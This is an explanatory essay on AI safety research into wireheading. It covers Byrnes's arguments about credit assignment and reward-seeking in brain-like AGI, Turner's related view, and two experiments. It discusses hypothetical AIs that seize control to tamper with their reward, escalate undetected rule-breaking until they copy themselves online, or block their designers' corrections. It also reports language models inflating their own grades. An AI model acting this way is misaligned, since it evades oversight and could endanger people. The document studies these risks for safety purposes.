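The distinction between weak and strong drives may matter less than it seems. An agent that values reward at 1,000 and everything else at 1 has only a weak drive by Byrnes's definition, but in most situations it would behave as if its drive were strong. Byrnes also allows that an agent with a weak drive might modify itself to have a strong one. The practical question is how much credit the concept of reward receives compared with everything else, and he names three things that affect this.

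### Timing, "finders keepers" and priors

Byrnes thinks credit goes mainly to whatever became active in the mind just before the prediction error, perhaps half a second earlier. The thought of candy comes before the reward, but awareness of the reward signal tends to come at the same time as the reward or after it, too late to get much credit.

The relevant interval can vary, however. When people feel sick, they develop an aversion to what they tasted a few hours earlier, because the neurons representing tastes stay flagged for hours. An agent would also weaken the protection by deliberately thinking about its reward signal in advance.

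**Finders keepers.** Credit assignment stops once the agent predicts a reward accurately, so the concept that first predicted the reward keeps the credit. In Byrnes's example, a child learns that candy is good and only years later learns that candy causes certain signals in the brain. The signals predict the reward just as well, but by then there is no prediction error left to make them attractive.

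The linear rule from the bun and accordion example shows the effect. In this illustration, which is not Byrnes's, the learning rate α is 0.25. Suppose "candy" already has a value of 10 and candy always brings a reward of 10. The person then starts thinking about "signal in my brain", which has a value of 0, whenever they eat candy. The predicted reward is 10 + 0, so the error is 0 and the new concept's value stays at 0 however much candy the person eats.

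If the person had both concepts from the start, each concept would gain 2.5 from the first piece of candy, 1.25 from the second and 0.625 from the third, and would end up at 5. This person would have a weak wireheading drive. A plan to produce the signal without the candy would be attractive, with a score of 5, but eating candy would score 10 because it activates both concepts.

Psychologists call this effect blocking, and Leon Kamin demonstrated it in rats in the late 1960s. One group of rats heard a noise before an electric shock on 16 trials, then got a noise and a light together before the shock on 8 more. A second group had only the 8 combined trials. Kamin then switched on the light alone while the rats were pressing a bar for food, and measured their fear by how much they slowed down. On his scale, 0 means a rat stopped pressing and 0.5 means the light made no difference. The rats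 that had only the combined trials scored 0.05. Those that had already learned about the noise scored 0.45, so they had learned almost nothing about the light.

In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the missing prediction error was responsible. They taught rats that a cue predicted sugar water, then added a second cue that gave no new information. In some rats, they imitated a positive prediction error by using laser light to activate dopamine neurons just as the expected sugar arrived. These rats later responded more to the second cue on its own than rats that had received the same stimulation at other times, so the artificial error had restored the learning that blocking would have prevented.

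Both experiments used simple sights and sounds, but Byrnes extends the principle to an abstract idea, an agent's concept of its own reward. The protection also depends on the agent predicting rewards accurately, so the concept of reward can gain value whenever a reward surprises the agent.

A learning algorithm may have priors that favour some kinds of concept over others. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that precedes a shock and to feel sick at a taste that precedes vomiting, but not to freeze at a taste or feel sick at a sound. Byrnes suggests that the part of the brain that predicts nausea may receive information about tastes but not about sounds.

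He thinks there may also be a bias towards simple functions of sensory input over abstract knowledge, though he admits he is confused about how this works. In people, such a bias would make wireheading less likely, because "the reward signal in my brain" is an abstract idea. It could have the opposite effect in an AI whose designers feed the reward signal into its world-model, since a number in a register is about as simple as an input can be. The participant who objected to weak learning algorithms similarly argued that an agent may well end up wireheading if the simplest policy is to care about memory registers.

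### After the first try

None of these factors offers much protection once the agent has wireheaded. Suppose the person with the candy tries a wire that delivers a reward of 100. "Use the wire" had a value of 0, so the error is 100, and a single use raises its value to 25, while candy stays at 10. A second use raises the wire's value to 43.75. Blocking doesn't help, because nothing the person already wanted had predicted this reward. If they were also thinking about "signal in my brain" during the first use, that concept gained 25 points, and other ways of producing the signal now look attractive.

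Byrnes therefore calls wireheading an attractor, like an addictive drug. The agent first decides whether to try it using a value function that hasn't been shaped by the experience, but after trying it, the agent decides whether to repeat it using one that has. Which life seems horrifying also depends on which came first. In *AGI and Wireheading*, Byrnes observes that people with a family would be appalled at the idea of neglecting them for a wire, while people already addicted to the wire might be just as appalled at giving it up for a family.

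An agent could take the first step without wanting reward. It might short a wire by accident, while testing its own hardware, or because someone told it to. If a single trial is enough, an agent with years of opportunities has to pass up every one.

### Why a wireheading agent would be dangerous

A rat with a wire in its brain will press a lever for 24 hours without stopping to eat or drink, until it collapses. In 2020, Byrnes was unsure whether a wireheading AI would be just as helpless. He later came to think that wireheading could lead to a catastrophe, including human extinction.

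Even an AI that can't plan while its reward is stuck at the maximum can plan beforehand. If it wireheads immediately, people will notice, shut it down and repair the fault. It would do better to first make sure that nobody can interfere, by taking control of its surroundings, the power grid or the whole world. It could also build a "bodyguard" AI to do this work while it wireheads.

Whether an AI would plan this carefully depends on how it pursues its goal. Byrnes described two men who care only about understanding the brain. One reads neuroscience without stopping to eat or sleep and dies within days. The other eats well, charms investors, treats his employees kindly so that they stay, and steals secrets from rival laboratories. Byrnes did not know which of them a single-minded AGI would resemble, but he thought an AGI like the second man was possible and would be far more dangerous.

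Formal work on reward maximisers suggests the same danger. Ring and Orseau found that, under reasonable conditions, their reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. Cohen and Hutter's article in The Conversation describes an agent that wants its camera to record a 1 for ever. It can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people who might interfere, so it would compete with humans for all the usable energy on Earth.

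That agent has a strong drive. An agent with a weak drive would weigh the wire against everything else it wanted, and Byrnes hopes that building caution into such an AI could help prevent a catastrophe. This depends on the agent's other desires outweighing its desire for the wire, which is least likely once it has tried the wire.

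## Whether continued learning turns the agent towards its reward

An agent that doesn't want its reward signal now might come to want it later, because its value function keeps updating. Each correction brings the value function closer to the reward function. If the value function became perfectly accurate for every possible plan, it would score the wire correctly, and the agent would wirehead. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, a post from his 2022 series that he revised in January 2026, Byrnes calls this a Catch-22, because without updates the agent's desires stay as random as they were at the start.

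Byrnes would judge each update by whether it brings the agent's desires closer to the designers' intention. The standard terms of AI alignment don't help with this judgment. Outer alignment means that the reward function rewards what the designers want, and inner alignment means that the value function correctly predicts the reward. By these definitions, an update that makes the agent value hacking its own reward improves inner alignment, because the prediction becomes more accurate. Byrnes accepts this but still doesn't want the update.

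However, a long run of small errors doesn't make the value function perfectly accurate, because it must also be right about plans the agent has never carried out. Under the linear rule used for the buns, a newcomer who eats the same bun ten thousand times learns to predict it perfectly but still gives "use the wire" a value of 0. Byrnes thinks the value function scores a new plan by matching pieces of it to older thoughts, which makes it least reliable when the agent has a new idea.

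The agent can also turn towards its reward gradually. Byrnes imagines an AGI in a laboratory that breaks a rule in some minor, deniable way. Nobody notices, the AGI gets what it wanted, and it comes to value breaking rules undetected slightly more. Through a series of such ordinary learning updates, it tries bolder violations, until it copies itself onto the internet and starts gathering power. This is specification gaming and not necessarily wireheading, but the same pressure favours both.

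### How the agent might protect its desires

Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (August 2025), he calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". An agent that understands how it learns can avoid wireheading for the same kind of reason. Because it never receives the resulting reward, its low opinion of wireheading can last indefinitely.

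An agent is more likely to achieve most aims if it keeps them. Byrnes describes a man leading a nuclear disarmament project who is offered a drug that would make him blissfully content with the world as it is. The man refuses because he wants the project to succeed. Byrnes expects an AGI with desires about the distant future to protect those desires by default, and it would have more direct methods than a person. It could set its own learning rate to zero, or inspect each update and reverse the ones it disliked. Even without access to its code, it might influence credit assignment by choosing what to think about when a reward arrives.

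These methods protect bad desires as well as good ones. Designers would be glad if an AI that cared about people refused to try the wire. But if they wanted an AI to dislike lying and it learned to dislike getting caught instead, it could use the same methods to stop them from correcting it. The desires an AI preserves may depend on the order in which it acquired them, and even on the random numbers it started with.

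In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes writes that he wouldn't mind his brain gradually coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but would mind very much if it gradually stopped him loving his children. By default, he expects DEDRA to sabotage the updating process to prevent changes of the second kind. The hoped-for exception is a corrigible DEDRA, which would like the process and want it to continue undisturbed. Designers might achieve this with a very precise reward function, or by finding the concept of "the process continuing undisturbed" in the world-model and giving it a high value. Byrnes suspects that either approach would need tools for reading the agent's concepts. He considers keeping the agent ignorant of its situation, or relying on computer security, less promising.

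The agent also has to become corrigible before it is able to interfere with its own learning. Early in training, it isn't corrigible but is too incompetent to interfere. Later it is competent enough, and its designers hope that by then it no longer wants to. Byrnes calls this a "terrifying handoff" between two different reasons for thinking the agent safe.

He is somewhat encouraged that people often welcome changes in their desires as they grow older, though he admits they may be rationalizing what they can't prevent. A commenter on the 2025 post doubted that this would carry over to an AGI far cleverer than any human, since ordinary people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting those goals from change. The commenter added that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had looked for an AI design that would stay correctable, but found the problem unexpectedly hard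 and failed.

Corrigibility could remove a protection against wireheading. An agent that endorses every update has no reason to avoid an experience that would make it addicted to wireheading. To keep the protection, it would have to endorse the updates its designers want and avoid the rest, which is harder to learn than a general liking for being updated.

Byrnes has since become more pessimistic about corrigibility in the broader sense of an AGI that wants to be a helpful assistant. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, from July 2026, he expects an AGI that seeks people's immediate approval to flatter them, and one that seeks their eventual approval to brainwash them. He tentatively prefers an AGI that takes pride in working out the truth and telling people, whether or not they like it. He expects this plan to fail, but says the others seem worse.

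### What designers could do

In 2021, Byrnes proposed locking the value of the reward concept at neutral and making the agent generally cautious. The linear rule shows a weakness of the lock, in an example that is not Byrnes's own. Suppose an agent uses a wire that delivers a reward of 100 while thinking about "use the wire" and "signal in my brain", which both start at a value of 0. Without a lock, the two concepts share the credit and each ends up at 50. If the designers lock "signal in my brain" at 0, all the credit goes to "use the wire", which ends up at 100. The lock stops the agent from looking for other ways to produce the signal, but the plan to use this wire is worth 100 in both cases.

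Caution has a different drawback, since a rule against doing anything unfamiliar would stop an AGI from devising and carrying out unconventional strategies on its own. By 2025, Byrnes expected that a useful AGI would have to act this way, because he saw no other way to compete with dangerous AGIs that had no such restraint.

The 2025 post considers a more general remedy. If too many updates would fit the agent's desires too closely to the reward function, designers could stop or limit updates to those desires. The agent would still learn facts, just as someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda updates their world-model without changing what they want. Byrnes thinks an AGI could remain very capable this way, since it could still plan with its improving world-model.

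He proposed one version in 2023. Designers would find a concept such as "human flourishing" in the world-model, give it a very high value, and limit later updates so that no other desire could rival it. He was never enthusiastic about this plan and has become more pessimistic since.

Byrnes thinks stopping all updates after a fixed time is too crude. In ordinary machine learning, stopping early can help because a system tends to learn the simple, general pattern before the quirks of its data. He doubts that an agent would learn good desires first. "Don't be misleading" is not obviously simpler than "don't get caught being misleading". He expects the agent to learn the second one first because being caught leads directly to people's annoyance, in which case stopping early would preserve the wrong desire.

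### The later dilemma

Limiting updates also creates a problem, because the agent's concepts keep changing after its desires are fixed. Suppose its designers give "helpfulness" a high value and then stop the updates. The agent then considers persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up the faith, which fits some of what people mean by helpfulness and conflicts with the rest. A person would think about the case from several angles and keep consulting their innate social reactions. The agent has no such reactions, and Byrnes doesn't know what it would do.

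He thinks people underestimate this problem because a phrase like "human flourishing" is nearly a synonym for "good" to them. They use their whole moral sense to decide whether some strange future counts as flourishing, so the concept seems to extend reliably to new cases, but an AGI might have learned only the pattern of past examples.

A commenter objected that Anthropic's Claude Opus, a language model, can already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, and that much of human morality comes from culture. Byrnes agreed that today's language models are "basically fine", but he doesn't expect the AGI he has in mind to learn by imitating human writing as they do.

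In the July 2026 notes, Byrnes restates the choice as the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". If the updates continue, new technologies will eventually put the agent in situations where the reward no longer matches what the designers meant. If they stop, the desires gradually lose their original meaning. Byrnes describes repeatedly rejecting one approach because of the first problem and the next because of the second, until no good solution seemed to exist. He now considers that reasoning a mistake, because humanity would face the same dilemma even if AGI were impossible.

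If he has to choose, Byrnes leans towards continued updating, since that is how people already live. He also expects an AGI with good values to use foresight to preserve the ones it considers important. So he relies partly on the self-protection that he regards as dangerous in an AGI with bad values. An AGI could begin by advising people, before anyone deployed radically new technology. That would postpone some of the difficult situations but not all of them, because he thinks philosophical reflection alone can overturn an agent's concepts.

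In the notes, Byrnes also withdraws a connection he had drawn between limited updating and kindness. In 2025, he imagined a supernatural being who offers him a bubble tea for his wife if he presses a button that vaporizes billions of peaceful aliens. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever know. He attributed his refusal partly to a limit on learning. People learn to recognise others' feelings mostly when those others are present, and don't unlearn it when they are absent, so harming someone far away still feels bad. He now thinks kindness comes from the human reward function responding to the belief that the aliens are happy or suffering, not from the limit on learning. Limited updating on its own produces things like phobias, which persist because a frightened person's own reaction keeps confirming the fear.

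Byrnes's emphasis shifted considerably after the 2021 essay, which stressed that a planning agent is generally not trying to maximise its reward. In the 2025 post, he stresses that learning systematically pushes the agent's desires towards the reward function, including the function's mistakes. By July 2026, he was working from a scenario in which the first brain-like AGI pursues its reward function, "or at least something vaguely related to" it, with no concern for human welfare.

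Byrnes still accepts his earlier account of how the agent chooses, but it describes the agent at only one moment. If the agent keeps learning for years, his 2021 answer of "might or might not" is much less reassuring than it sounded then, unless something interrupts the updates or gives them a better target.

### Turner's version of the argument

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that "reward is not the optimization target". Like Byrnes, Turner treats reward as something that changes an agent through credit assignment, not as a description of what the agent wants. If the agent never thinks about reward before receiving it, training has no reward-seeking thoughts to strengthen. Some theorems show that reinforcement learners converge on the best possible behaviour if they keep trying every option. Turner replies that real agents don't, and may never try wireheading.

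Turner began with model-free methods, which make an action more likely after it has led to more reward than usual. These methods don't directly reinforce reward tampering in an agent that has never done it. Byrnes's agent, by contrast, can estimate the reward from a plan it has never tried.

A commenter on Turner's essay thought this difference was important. They expected powerful AI to be model-based and to explore creatively, because useful rewards are rare in the real world and no agent can search through every possible sequence of actions. They thought such an agent would be much more likely to discover wireheading. Turner had considered some model-based designs too, and a reader of Byrnes's 2021 post thought much the same considerations applied to both kinds.

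Byrnes can answer that thinking of a plan doesn't make it attractive. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because something has to make new plans attractive if the agent is to explore. He thinks an AGI may need an innate curiosity drive to become powerful, though designers could probably switch it off later. While the drive is on, the agent might try wireheading simply because it is new, and trying it once could make it want more.

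### Two experiments with learning agents

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic and writing one-sentence summaries of news articles. In the control condition, the reward was an external score. In the second, the models also graded their own answers, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In the third, their own grade was the reward. Each run lasted 500 rounds.

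Africa and Ting first proved that inflating the grade is the best policy in the third condition. Suppose the maximum reward per step is 1, honest work earns at most r per step, and each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's, where γ is below 1. A model that always gives itself full marks collects 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). A model that works honestly for one step and inflates its grades from then on collects at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r, so inflating from the start earns more whenever r is below 1.

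The models learned to inflate their grades. On summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. The gap between grade and accuracy was about 0.92 on summaries and about 0.20 on film reviews. When the grades had no effect on reward, the gap on summaries was still about 0.55, so ordinary overconfidence accounted for much of the inflation. Mistral also inflated its arithmetic grades, but still got 75% of the answers right.

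This is good evidence that training strengthens tampering when tampering is easy and frequent. The models had to state a grade every time, so they didn't need to discover anything, and a high grade immediately brought a high reward. They were trained with REINFORCE, which adjusts a policy directly, and had no separate world-model or value function. The experiment also can't show whether the models wanted reward or had only learned to write high numbers.

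In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested rewards modelled on bodily needs. In the main task, an agent in a small grid had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also had three needs: to explore, to grasp objects and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew at every step until the agent did something to relieve it. The total drive D was the sum of the squared needs, and the extra reward at each step was the fall in D. Some agents had a tamper action that reset all three needs to zero.

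Pressing the tamper button can never bring the total of this reward above 0.75. At the start, D is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, so pressing the button at once gives a reward of 0.75. If each need then grows by 1/160 per step and the agent does nothing else, after 16 steps each need is 0.1 and D is 0.03. A second press gives 0.03, which only recovers what the agent lost while the needs were growing. Reaching the goal quickly adds almost 1 more, so the best strategy is to press once or twice and still solve the task.

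The agents learned the main task in 2 of 80 training runs with the tamper action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. They learned a second task in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it. A penalty of 0.01 for each use of the action hardly helped, but a penalty of 0.1 restored learning in every run. In one comparison, agents with no needs learned the task in 11 of 20 runs, while agents with needs they could reset learned it in 1 of 20.

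Metoyer calls this wireheading, but the agents had not learned to maximise their reward. After two million steps, they still chose among their seven actions almost at random, and they earned less than a competent agent would have earned from the same reward function. An easy source of reward had stopped them from learning the behaviour that would have earned more. The result comes from two small grid tasks and one learning algorithm. Only after the experiments did Metoyer check, on 200 sampled layouts of each task, that solving the task earned more reward than the easy source did. Metoyer also reports that 9 of the study's 23 hypotheses failed.

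The algorithm, PPO, is model-free, so it has no world-model to plan with, though like Byrnes's design it has a value function, which it trains alongside the policy. These agents could also press the tamper button from their first step, and an agent acting at random would soon do so. Byrnes's argument concerns an agent that understands what the button does before ever pressing it, and neither experiment included such an agent.
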